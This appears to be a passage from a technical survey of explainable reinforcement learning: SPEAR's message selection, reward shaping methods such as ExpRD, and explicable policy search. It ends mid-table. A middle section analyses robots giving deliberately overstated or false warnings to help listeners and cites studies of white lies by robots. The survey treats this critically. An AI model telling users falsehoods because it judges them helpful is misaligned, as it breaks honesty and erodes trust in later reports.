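The robot now has a list of bad states and a desired path, which is the best route it can find. It chooses its words with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each predicate j has a variable xⱼ that is 1 if the message includes it and 0 if not. The program minimises

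Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every bad state i

Here cⱼ is the cost of using predicate j, for example its length. The value of uᵢⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true of bad state i, so the constraint requires the message to cover every state on the list. The value of vₖⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true of state k on the desired path. The large penalty L discourages messages that warn people away from that path.

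Suppose two cells are on fire, the penalty is 1,000 and each word in a phrase adds 1. "Centre hallway" covers both fires. "North half" also covers both, but includes one cell of the escape route. "Near room 3" covers only one fire.

| Phrases in the message | Cost of the words | Fires covered | Escape cells covered | Objective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre hallway | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| North half | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1,002 |
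| Near room 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3, but breaks the constraint |
| Centre hallway, near room 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| North half, near room 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1,005 |

The robot says that the centre hallway is on fire. It would not choose "near room 3", even if there were no penalty for using that phrase, because the person could still walk into the other fire.

A solution with a value below L, as here, can be used as it is. If some burning cell has no predicate that covers it, there is no solution. The remaining possibility is a solution with a value above L, which means that the available predicates are too coarse for the chosen route.

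That would happen if the vocabulary lacked "centre hallway", since the best message would then be "north half", at 1,002. SPEAR then looks for a route that avoids the area the phrase covers. It penalizes the overlapping escape cell in its working copy of the true reward, although nothing is wrong with that cell, and plans again. Suppose the original escape took 15 steps, worth 85 points, and the best route that stays out of the north half takes 22, worth 78. "North half" no longer overlaps the desired path, so its value falls to 2 and the robot can use it, but the person loses 7 points because the vocabulary lacked the better phrase. The loop repeats until the robot finds a message with a low value or runs out of solutions.

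One formula in the paper looks wrong. It requires the person's final policy to come within ε of the best possible reward, but writes the condition as

|E_π*(R) − E_π*ₕ(Rₕ)| ≤ ε

where R is the true reward, Rₕ the believed one, and π* and π*ₕ the best policies for each. This scores the person's plan by the person's own belief. Someone who expects to reach an exit in five steps, unaware of the fire in between, thinks the plan is worth 95. If the best real route is worth 85, the gap is only 10, so with ε at 10 this person would pass the test and then walk into the fire. Elsewhere the paper scores the updated policy by the reward the robot is aiming for, and the condition should presumably do the same.

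### Tests on robots and simulated evacuees

In one demonstration, Sawyer, the robot arm from the Sudoku study, cleared a table in the belief that everything on it was trash. Movo, a robot made by Kinova, watched and had more accurate information. When Sawyer reached for an energy drink, Movo inferred the mistake, simulated what would follow and announced, "There is a Bad Reward when energy drink is in the trash." Sawyer then updated its reward and planned again. Movo could not have sent a new reward function because the two robots represented the table differently, but they shared the predicates. Sawyer was an ideal listener because its belief was literally a reward function that a program could edit.

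The evacuation tests put a simulated person in a randomly generated building, which they first explored without fires, learning the shortest path to the nearest exit they had found. The program then started fires at random, and SPEAR sent a message that changed the person's policy. Tabrez and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each map on 25 by 25 grids, both with reliable movement and with moves that went as intended only 85 percent of the time. Average reward rose substantially after the message in both versions. The predicates covered random round regions instead of rooms and corridors, so the algorithm had to use predicates that did not match the building's layout.

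The evacuees were programs that accepted every message and recalculated their route perfectly. The results therefore show that the algorithm finds messages that work on a listener who updates exactly as it assumes, but not that frightened people would respond the same way.

SPEAR is also much faster than its predecessor. When the words suited the original route, it found a message within 50 seconds using nearly 10,000 predicates, and the time grew about linearly with the number of predicates. The older Quine–McCluskey method took 60 to 120 seconds with only 10 predicates. SPEAR is faster partly because it works out beforehand which states each predicate covers.

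The two counts may not be comparable, though, because SPEAR treats a combination such as "in the hallway and near the stairs" as a predicate in its own right. If the 10,000 include combinations, they could come from as few as 14 basic predicates, which can form 16,383 combinations. SPEAR's advantage would still be considerable. If the older method's time doubles with each new predicate, going from 10 to 14 would increase it from one or two minutes to between 16 and 32.

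The linear trend is not guaranteed, because set cover is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Runs in which SPEAR had to look for another route took longer, though they sometimes became suddenly faster when a new predicate happened to fit. In these tests the size of the map affected the running time more than the size of the vocabulary did, so Tabrez and colleagues suggest that simplifying the map is the better way to save time.

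### Tests on people

The 2025 paper adds two studies with human participants, both using pictures and multiple-choice questions. In one, 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics considered five tasks. Two involved crossing a grid, two involved searching a burning building for victims, and one involved clearing a table. The participants chose an action, saw the best behaviour, and ranked three messages by how likely each would have been to produce that behaviour. The messages were raw coordinates, an exact description such as "the red cereal and purple cereal", and a relaxed description such as "cereals".

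The relaxed messages generally ranked best for usefulness, ease of understanding and mental effort, and 9 of the 12 researchers would have chosen them for further tasks. Exact wording ranked below raw coordinates in the grid tasks but above them in the more complicated ones. The statistical test treated the three ranks from each person as if they came from different people, which inflates the test statistic by about 46 percent when 12 people rank three messages. After a correction, the strongest differences would still be significant, but those close to the usual 5 percent threshold would not.

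The ranking exercise also favours relaxed wording, which a real task might not. Participants had already seen the right answer, so an overstatement could not mislead them.

The second study comes closer to testing whether people update as SPEAR assumes. Tabrez and colleagues recruited 38 people online and gave half of them relaxed statements about reward, such as "There are bad rewards in the purple and orange cells." The other half read step-by-step instructions. Everyone then chose again.

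| Average | Statement about reward | Step-by-step plan | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, out of 5 tasks | 4.31 | 4.74 | 0.157 |
| Tasks with accurate knowledge, out of 5 | 4.11 | 1.82 | < 0.0001 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 4.66 | 0.009 |
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 2.73 | 0.076 |

People who read about the reward chose correctly 86 percent of the time, so most of them could turn a short statement into a plan, at least on a small picture with no time pressure. The instructions may still produce slightly better choices, since they gave people the answer and nineteen people per group are too few to rule out a small difference. The instructions left out where the bad cells were, which explains much of the gap in knowledge. The difference in trust resembles the one among the treasure hunters, who trusted drones that showed them evidence more than drones that only compared results.

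### A hallway that is mostly not on fire

Suppose the centre hallway has 30 cells and two are burning. The message that the hallway is on fire is false for the other 28. SPEAR's objective function penalizes a false warning only if it touches the desired path, so a phrase that wrongly covers 28 safe cells off that path scores as well as an accurate phrase of the same length. If the accurate phrase is longer, the robot chooses the false one.

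Tabrez and colleagues accept this deliberately, for reasons that are strongest in an emergency. A short message takes less time to hear and remember, and a visitor who doesn't know the building can still act on it. Imprecision also does less harm in a warning than in a promise. Someone who believes a whole hallway is burning only has to avoid it, but someone who hears that the exit is "in the north half" has to search for it. The exaggeration may even keep the person safe for longer if the fire spreads.

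People do something similar in conversation. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, note that people often round the time to the nearest five minutes, but give it exactly to someone setting a watch. They model a speaker as maximising

λ · helpfulness + (1 − λ) · honesty

Honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Helpfulness is the true reward the listener can expect after hearing the statement, and λ is the weight the speaker gives to helpfulness. Suppose the visitor escapes after hearing the false statement about the hallway, a helpfulness of 1, but is lost after hearing the true one about room 3, a helpfulness of 0. The false statement is then worth 2λ − 1 and the true one 1 − λ, so the speaker chooses the false one if λ is above two thirds. Liu and colleagues describe intermediate values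 of λ as typical of people. SPEAR in effect sets λ to 1.

Problems can arise when the listener keeps using a message for later choices. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated this with nine objects, each worth the points for its colour plus the points for its shape. A speaker who knew the points sent one message, such as "circles are worth 2", to a listener who knew nothing and had to choose among three of the objects. If circles are actually worth 1, the message is false but may still lead the listener to the best of the three. Sumers and colleagues then tested how well the same belief served the listener across all 84 possible sets of three.

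| What the speaker aimed for | True statements | Listener's reward in the present choice | Listener's reward across all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| The single best action now | 33% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| High expected reward now | 36% | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| High expected reward, with all nine objects on offer | 53% | not applicable | 0.949 |

False statements more than doubled the listener's reward in the present choice and reduced it only slightly in other choices. But this comparison makes them look better than they are, because the speaker who cared only about accuracy picked true facts at random, including useless ones. Speakers who aimed for high reward and considered all nine objects told the truth more often and served the listener much better. When Sumers and colleagues made this kind of speaker choose the best message every time, it always told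 the truth, and the listener's reward across all choices rose to 1.28. The listeners were simulated and took every statement literally, so the exact figures will not carry over to people. Still, the pattern suggests that an overstatement suits a visitor who will leave the building and never return, but not a firefighter who may need to cross the hallway ten minutes later.

SPEAR's integer program could account for this if the designer added the firefighter's likely later routes to the desired path. "Centre hallway" would then incur the penalty, and the robot would look for a more precise description. But the robot would have to predict what the listener will need, which is harder than planning one escape.

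People have long disagreed about whether speakers should above all be truthful or relevant. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues trace this dispute to how theories judge a statement, some by the listener's beliefs and others by the listener's actions. Research on robot explanations has a similar divide. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) requires an explanation to be compatible with the robot's own model of the task, and points out that a robot without this restriction could deceive people. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* defines a lie as communicating information the agent knows is false. By that definition, a robot that knows about the 28 safe cells is lying about them, even though it is trying to help.

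Rewording would often avoid the lie. "There is fire in the centre hallway, so keep out" is true, almost as short, and sends the visitor the same way. This does not always work. "Some of the cereals are not trash" is also true, but it does not specify which ones a robot clearing the table should leave.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online about a comparable choice. In their scenario, two teammates are searching a building after an earthquake, and one wonders why the other is taking a roundabout route. The honest answer is a list of places blocked by rubble. Falsely saying that one particular door is blocked would explain the route just as well. Participants were fairly receptive to this white lie, and about 60 percent approved of it when the listener was a robot. When they learned that the teammate would find out, they approved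 only if that teammate was a robot.

More respondents supported a summary saying that the left and right parts of the building do not connect in the upper part of the map, which was accurate even though the speaker had not reasoned that way when planning. Only 15 percent objected to it between two humans, and support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot was explaining itself to a person. Respondents favoured simplifying over saying something untrue, although they were judging a hypothetical case and people who have just heard a false fire warning may react differently.

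*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) draws a related contrast between two robots. One solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula but explains it with a simple figure, which seems to do no harm. The other breaks a cup, buys a replacement and says the old cup was dirty, which is more troubling. The hallway warning falls between these cases because it is false but helps the listener and doesn't hide a mistake by the robot.

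An overstatement could also weaken later warnings. SPEAR assumes that listeners always add the whole correction to their believed reward. But someone who hears that the hallway is on fire, then sees a clear floor, may discount the next message even if that one is exact. Participants in the group's two studies never had to rely on the robot again after catching it in an exaggeration, so the high trust ratings for relaxed messages don't show how long that trust would last.

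## Rewriting an agent's reward so that it is simple and still teaches the same behaviour

RARE and SPEAR change what a person believes about the agent's reward without changing the reward. That does not help when the reward is unreadable, for example because a designer has assigned a number to every state to speed up training, or because a neural network has learned the reward from data. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a designer can replace the agent's reward, or a copy made for inspection, with one that people can read and that should still teach the same behaviour.

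### How the added terms cancel

The standard way to move between such rewards is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced to help agents learn faster. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for each step to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the change made earlier with the function h, written for a single step. Take a chain of three states, A, B and C. The agent starts in A and can stay put or move one place at each step. The run ends at C, and the only reward is +10 for the step from B to C. Let γ be 0.9 and the potentials of A, B and C be 9, 10 and 0.

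| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 | −0.9 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 | −1.9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 | −1 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 | 0 |

Going straight to C is worth 9 under the original reward and 0 under the new one. Waiting in A for one step first is worth 8.1 and −0.9, and turning back once at B is worth 7.29 and −1.71. Every route loses exactly 9, so their order stays the same. For the direct route, the added terms come to

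[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] = γ²Φ(C) − Φ(A)

The potential of B appears with one sign when the agent arrives and the opposite sign when it leaves, so it cancels out, and only the potentials at the two ends of the route remain. The agent can't choose where it starts, and the potential of C is zero.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must be zero in every state where a run can end, including the state where training cuts a run short. Suppose A had a side exit with no reward but a potential of 20. The agent would get 0.9 × 20 − 9 = 9 for leaving through it and 0 for following the proper route, so it would learn to take the side exit.

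Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is safe unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth for ever than by arriving. If the 3 points come from a potential instead, the bicycle loses them again when it steps back. Klassen also quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because they rewarded progress and did not penalise retreat.

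The potentials in the chain are the values of the states under the best policy, as in the earlier grid. The new rewards penalise every mistake immediately, so an agent doesn't have to look ahead, but a person who reads them won't see the +10.

Rewards with the same best policy can still differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns from them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko show that the potentials therefore have to suit the initial Q-values. In a 25-by-25 grid shaped with the optimal values, their agent had not converged after 100,000 steps if its Q-values all started at 1 or at −1. It learned fast when they started at 0, and its performance was steadiest when they started just below 0. An action's estimate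 rises after the first try only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. In the chain, a starting value of 1 makes this threshold 0.1, so the estimate falls even after a perfect move, which earns 0.

### A reward with a limited number of entries

*Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) presents ExpRD, a method that looks for a reward short enough to read and still quick to learn from. In its setup, a teacher who already knows the original reward and its best policies writes a new reward for the agent to train on. "Explicable" here means that the reward is sparse and informative.

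The first requirement is that any policy that is best under the new reward must also have been best under the old one. The teacher picks one or more of the old best policies as targets and requires, for each target π and every state s,

Q̂(s, π(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, a) + δ(s)

for every action a that was not optimal before. Q̂ is the Q-value under the new reward for an agent that follows π, and δ(s) is the smallest amount by which a wrong action in s used to fall short. This is looser than potential-based shaping, which preserves all the best policies. Of the five shortest paths to the +100 in the earlier grid, an ExpRD reward may favour only one.

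The condition does not quite guarantee what Devidze and colleagues say it does when several policies are equally good and the teacher lists only one. Suppose a hall has two equally good routes to the goal, one through a left room and one through a right room with a one-way door. The target policy goes left, and the agent receives a reward of 10 on the step after it reaches the goal. The condition allows a new reward that adds 10 points for crossing the right room, because it never compares the two rooms, which were both optimal, and it calculates the hall's value as if the agent always turned left. But with γ at 0.95, an agent in the left room now expects 9.5 from going on to the goal and 17.6 from going back and through the right room, so it would turn back. Listing every optimal policy as a target fixes this.

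Sparseness is the number of states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. Devidze and colleagues describe it as a proxy for how easily people can interpret the reward. The teacher sets a budget B, the maximum number of non-goal states that can have a non-zero reward.

Informativeness measures how far ahead an agent has to look before it can tell a good action from a bad one. Let δₕ(s, a) be the advantage of the target action over action a when the agent counts only the immediate reward and those of the next h steps, and let δ∞(s, a) be the full advantage under the original reward. The score is

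I(R) = −Σ max(0, δ∞(s, a) − δₕ(s, a))

added up over states, wrong actions and a chosen set of horizons h. The best possible score is 0. In the chain, moving right from A is really worth 0.9 more than staying. With h at 0, an agent with the original reward sees 0 for both moves, a shortfall of 0.9. With the shaped reward it sees 0 against −0.9, so nothing is missing.

Once the teacher has decided which states may carry a reward, finding the most informative reward values is a concave optimisation problem with linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. A solution always exists because the original reward meets all the constraints. Choosing the states is harder, so ExpRD starts with only the goal and repeatedly adds the state that raises the score most. With 48 candidates and a budget of five, it solves 48 + 47 + 46 + 45 + 44 = 230 of these problems, whereas trying every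 set of five would require solving about 1.7 million.

A greedy search can miss the best set. Devidze and colleagues prove that, for a slightly modified score and under several technical assumptions, greedy search achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−c) of the best possible improvement, where the constant c depends on the problem. This guarantee is 63 percent when c is 1 and just under 10 percent when c is 0.1.

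### Four rooms and a key

The main test used a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The agent received 10 points for taking the "right" action in the top right corner and nothing anywhere else, and each action had a one in ten chance of going astray. Devidze and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on each reward and measured its performance by the original reward, averaging over 40 runs. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), gives the full results. The last two columns show how many training episodes the agent needed to reach 75 and 95 percent of the total expected reward.

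| Reward used in training | States with a reward | Informativeness | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.156 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Shaped with the optimal values | 49 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Written by hand | 6 | −0.112 | never | never |
| Shaped with values from the handwritten reward | 49 | −0.080 | 79 | 146 |
| ExpRD, states picked by hand | 6 | −0.107 | 773 | 14,252 |
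| ExpRD, budget of 3 | 4 | −0.084 | 474 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, budget of 5 | 6 | −0.071 | 280 | 822 |
| ExpRD, no limit | 49 | 0 | 48 | 90 |

With rewards in six states, ExpRD's agent learned 25 times faster than with the original reward, but 55 times slower than with the dense reward. The handwritten reward gave +1 for a correct action in each of five useful places and −1 for the others, and it failed in much the same way as the bicycle reward. If we ignore random moves, collecting +1 on every second step forever is worth about 10.3, which is more than reaching the goal is worth.

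ExpRD found the doorways between the rooms without help. When the designers chose the places, favouring the doorways and the centre of a room, the agent needed 17 times as many episodes to reach 95 percent. People's sense of which places matter may therefore be a poor guide to what helps an agent learn. The informativeness score is also only a rough guide. The unlimited ExpRD reward and the shaped reward both score a perfect 0, but the agent took six times as long to learn with one as with the other, and a reward with a score of −0.080 did better than one with −0.071.

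In the second environment, the agent moves along a line and must pick up a key near one end before reaching a goal at the other. The line has too many positions for ExpRD to handle one by one, so Devidze and colleagues merged them into 20 segments, each with and without the key. They designed a reward for those 40 states and applied it to the full line. The agent never learned the task from the original reward, but it did learn from an ExpRD reward with a budget of five, which strongly rewarded picking up the key.

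In both tests the original reward was already the easiest to read. "Ten points for leaving through the top right corner" rewards a single state, and ExpRD replaced it with rewards in six. A designer who only wants people to know the goal could show them the original reward and train the agent on the dense one, since the two have the same best policies. ExpRD is more useful when people need to read the reward used for training. Devidze and colleagues mention games and training simulators, where the learner is a person, and defence against attackers who tamper with a reward during training. An auditor could check six states by eye much more easily than a table of 196 numbers, one for each cell and action.

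### Rewards that change as the agent learns

ExpRD writes the reward once, although an agent's mistakes change as it learns. In ExpAdaRD (Explicable and Adaptive Reward Design), the teacher looks at the learner's current policy at intervals and revises the reward to suit. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a new score by asking how much a single learning step would improve the policy. In its simplest form it is

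Σ w(s) · π(a | s)² · [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] · [R(s, a) − R̄(s)]

where π is the learner's policy. A(s, a) is how much an action gains or loses compared with the target policy according to the original reward, and R is the new reward. The barred terms are averages over what the learner currently does in that state. The weight w(s) is large for states that both the learner and the target policy visit often. The score rises when the new reward pays more for actions that are better than the learner's habits.

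In the earlier grid, a first step left is worth 11.2 points less than a step right. Suppose a learner considers only these two moves, and the teacher gives a reward of +1 for right and −1 for left. Before weighting, this reward scores 2.8 if the learner picks each move half the time, but only 0.36 once the learner goes right nine times out of ten. The teacher then does better to concentrate on other states.

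ExpAdaRD also applies its invariance condition to every action, including those that tie for best, which closes the gap in ExpRD's condition. It replaces the budget with a fixed structure. In the four rooms, the reward could vary only between ten regions, so with four actions it had 40 numbers. In the key task, the reward followed a small tree that split on whether the agent had the key and whether it was at the key or the goal.

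Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla prove that, with no such structure imposed, learners that always take the action with the highest immediate reward reach the target behaviour in a number of rounds that depends on the number of actions and not on the number of states. In their experiments, agents learned faster with their reward than with the original reward or ExpRD's. The advantage was larger when the learners started with different bad habits, such as taking a wrong action half the time at doorways. They warn that a changing reward could make learning unstable.

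It also makes the reward harder for people to understand. Each version may be simple, but no single version describes what the agent was trained to do. Someone checking an agent after 200,000 episodes would have to read a long series of rewards, and the series differs from one learner to the next.

Devidze's thesis compares both methods with a wider set and adds a third, ExploRS (Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping), for tasks where no teacher knows the best policy. The agent creates its own extra rewards, partly to encourage visits to unfamiliar states. ExploRS learned faster than the methods it was compared with in the thesis's tests, including some where other methods got stuck on a small distracting reward. It was not designed to make rewards readable, and the thesis's comparison lists readability as not applicable to self-designed rewards.

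### Simplifying a copy for inspection

The teacher in ExpRD knows the true reward. When an agent has learned its reward from human demonstrations or choices, nobody may have a correct version to start from, and people need to inspect the learned reward before they rely on it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose simplifying it first. Their method searches all the rewards that potential-based shaping can produce from the learned one and picks the simplest by some measure of complexity. A person then looks at a picture of the simplified reward, which is never used to train the agent.

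A small neural network represents the potential, and the program gradually adjusts it to lower the cost. The learned reward can be a black box, because the program only needs its outputs. Jenner and Gleave try two kinds of cost. One measures the average size of the rewards, either as |r| or as log(1 + |r|), and favours sparse rewards. The other measures how much the reward changes from one step to the next and favours smooth rewards. They regard sparsity and smoothness as each sufficient for readability but not necessary, and suggest showing people the best result for each cost and letting them choose.

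Small rewards are not the same as few rewards, however, and the chain of three states shows how the two can come apart.

| Version of the chain | Non-zero rewards | Sum of \|r\| | Sum of log(1 + \|r\|) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with +10 at the end | 1 | 10 | 2.398 |
| Shaped, with zeros and penalties | 3 | 3.8 | 2.400 |

By the first measure, the best potential is the one that removes the +10, so the search would show a person three small penalties instead of one clear goal. The original reward is slightly better by the logarithmic measure.

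This did not happen in Jenner and Gleave's experiments, probably because hiding the goal in their 100-cell grids would have put small penalties on hundreds of moves. They took a reward of 1 on a single goal square and disguised it with three kinds of potential, one of them random. The search recovered something close to the original each time. It also recovered a reward for following a diagonal path, which is not sparse.

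Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on simulated preferences between pairs of runs and on simulated expert demonstrations. In the grids, preprocessing tended to make the goal slightly easier to see, but the results were still very noisy, and the models learned from demonstrations were further from the true reward than those learned from preferences. The method did better on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When plotted over time, the simplified rewards were much cleaner than the learned ones, and the sparse version was cleaner than the smooth one.

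Simplification can also help people find errors in a learned reward. The search can remove any complication that is only potential-based shaping, so noise that remains is probably a real error. Someone inspecting the raw reward could not tell the shaping from the errors.

Searching a wider range of changes to the reward might remove more of the noise. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. For example, if a move has two possible outcomes, the designer can shift reward from one to the other as long as the move's average reward stays the same. But this is safe only while the odds of each outcome stay the same, and Jenner and Gleave wanted a simplified reward that would remain equivalent in new environments. Their narrower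 search preserves the ranking of all policies, but shaping can still make a task easier or harder to learn, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from what the simplified one suggests.

### Whether fewer numbers are easier to understand

None of these papers tested the assumption that people understand a sparse reward better than a dense one. The experiments with ExpRD and ExpAdaRD measured how fast agents learn, and Jenner and Gleave judged their pictures themselves. Devidze acknowledges testing the thesis's rewards only on reinforcement learning agents and proposes studies with human learners, for instance in surgical simulators.

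A sparse reward is a reasonable choice when the task is to reach a particular place or avoid a few others. A single +10 in a corner shows the goal at a glance, and a misplaced entry is easy to spot. But a person who knows only that the agent gets 10 points at an exit can't tell which way it will go or why it avoids a certain corridor. A dense reward makes this clearer because it attaches a penalty to the wrong turn.

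Readers can also mistake rewards for intermediate steps for what the designer wants. In the key task, ExpRD gives a large reward for picking up the key, so a reader could easily conclude that the designer wants keys collected. The original reward gives none for the key, which matters only because reaching the goal earns nothing without it. ExpRD's numbers mix what the designer wants with hints about how to achieve it, and the table doesn't distinguish the two.

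A reward with many entries can still be easy to read. If a cleaning robot loses a point on each of 200 carpeted cells, its reward is dense, but "stay off the carpet" describes it. A reward on five unrelated cells with five different values is 40 times sparser but needs a longer description. A better measure might count the phrases a person needs, as SPEAR does when selecting words. ExpAdaRD's regions and trees are a step towards this, since "anywhere in this room" covers many cells with one number.

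Other researchers have built rewards in readable forms from the start. Devidze's thesis describes reward machines, which break a task into stages with a separate reward for each, and a method by Bewley and Lécué that fits a tree-shaped reward to people's preferences. Devidze considers these structured rewards interpretable, but does not credit them with preserving the best policy or speeding up learning. The thesis also suggests writing rewards in temporal logic, which could express a rule such as charging the battery before going to the goal.

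More recent work tends to express rewards as short formulas or program code. Shi and Knox use a few weighted terms, while *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* uses reward functions with named components. A named component can make clear whether a number is a goal or a hint, which a table of numbers alone cannot. But these methods are designed to capture what people want, and a reward that does so may well teach different behaviour from the one it replaces.

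## Adding to the reward so that the agent does what people expect

If an onlooker sees only what the agent does, a designer can add a term to the agent's reward for acting as the onlooker expects. The agent may then do the task less well. Making the reward readable does not help this onlooker, and reward shaping cannot help either, because it does not change the agent's best behaviour.

### How large a weight it takes

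The agent then maximises

task reward + λ × expectation score

where the weight λ (lambda) sets how much task reward the agent will give up to match expectations. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) introduced the idea in the form of costs, with a robot minimising the cost of its plan plus a weight times the distance from the plan people expect.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each step. It loses another 20 for crossing a busy aisle, or another 8 if it crosses at the quiet end. An onlooker who doesn't know about these penalties expects the direct route, and the robot also loses λ points for every cell where it departs from that route.

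| Route | Steps | Task reward | Unexpected cells | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the aisle | 14 | 86 | 8 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| Across the quiet end | 12 | 80 | 4 | 76 | 72 | 68 |
| Direct | 10 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

At λ = 1 the robot still goes around. Between 1.5 and 2.5 it switches to the quiet end, a compromise that neither the task reward nor the onlooker's belief would produce alone. Above 2.5 it takes the direct route and loses 16 points on every delivery.

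### Learning what the observer expects

In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), Gong and Zhang apply this approach to reinforcement learning, where outcomes can be random and movement can be continuous. Their first example is a drone in a heavy wind that the observer doesn't know about. The observer expects a nearly straight flight, which the wind makes impossible. A wide curve is the most efficient alternative, but a zigzag along the straight line probably looks more normal to the observer.

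Gong and Zhang write the agent's problem as maximising

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − λ · KL(p_A ‖ p_H)

The first part is the ordinary discounted task reward. p_A is the probability of each path under the agent's policy and the true dynamics, and p_H is the probability the observer would assign to that path. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they match.

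A seemingly simpler reward, for taking probable paths, can favour a robot that matches the observer's expectations less closely. Suppose the observer expects a robot to pass a pillar on the left 60 percent of the time and on the right 40 percent. A robot that always goes left takes paths with an average probability of 0.6, while one that mixes them as expected averages 0.52. The divergence is 0.51 for the first robot and 0 for the second, so penalising divergence favours the second.

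To calculate the divergence directly, the agent would need the observer's beliefs about the dynamics, T_H, and the policy the observer expects, π_H, which also depends on the reward they have in mind. Gong and Zhang consider learning both possible but impractical, because the two are entangled in everything the observer says. They learn a single surrogate reward instead:

u(s, a) = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s)

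The agent never needs the two parts separately, since the divergence contains only their sum. To learn u, the program shows people pairs of short clips and asks which is more expected. It assumes that they choose the first clip with probability

exp(Σu₁) / [exp(Σu₁) + exp(Σu₂)]

where each sum runs over one clip. Suppose the observer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the agent will brake and a 90 percent chance that braking has the result shown. That step has a probability of 0.72. If steering and its result have a probability of 0.18, the formula predicts that the observer will call the braking clip more expected 80 percent of the time.

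Gong and Zhang prove that a unique u matches the observer's expectations, and describe it as carrying the necessary and sufficient information. Both claims are less secure in practice. The right-hand side of the definition depends on the next state s′, but u(s, a) does not, so it can't distinguish a surprising result of an action from an ordinary result of the same action. Comparisons between clips of equal length also leave the overall level of u undetermined, because adding a constant to every step doesn't change any of the answers. In a task that ends at a goal, that level affects whether the agent hurries. Gong and Zhang simply normalise the learned values.

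After substituting u, the agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r + λ(u + H_T + H_π))]

H_π is the entropy, or randomness, of the agent's choices, and H_T is the entropy of their results. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning also adds H_π to the reward, to encourage exploration and make the policy more robust. Here the term comes from the divergence, which penalises the agent for varying its behaviour more or less than the observer expects. H_T is more unusual, because it rewards the agent for going where outcomes are random. Gong and Zhang reason that an agent's choices matter less there, so a difference between its policy and the expected one is less noticeable. With an exact u, the three terms inside the brackets average to zero at most, so the agent can't gain from randomness, but this isn't guaranteed when u is estimated and rescaled.

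During training, the agent repeatedly collects runs, learns a model of the dynamics from them, asks about pairs of clips for which it can't predict the answer well, refits u and improves its policy.

### Ice, sand and sleet

Gong and Zhang first tested the method with simulated observers on four small maps, each with a goal worth 100 points and a pit worth -100. On two maps, the observer wrongly believed that the agent was likely to fall into the pit if it went near. On the other two, the observer thought that ice was dangerous and sand was easy to cross. In fact, the agent handled ice well, while sand trapped it on one map and only slowed it on the other.

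The table gives the average return and then the published explicability score. The comparison agents used a policy learned from the task reward alone, a policy learned from the observer's expectations alone, or the product of two policies, one learned from each.

| Map | Both rewards | Task reward only | Expectations only | Policies multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first layout | 95.5 / 94.9 | 97.5 / 92.6 | 74.5 / 73.0 | 93.9 / 89.2 |
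| Pit, second layout | 94.1 / 92.1 | 95.7 / 91.0 | 23.3 / 20.9 | 95.6 / 90.7 |
| Ice or trapping sand | 96.8 / 94.7 | 94.5 / 91.9 | −50.8 / −50.8 | −178.8 / −181.5 |
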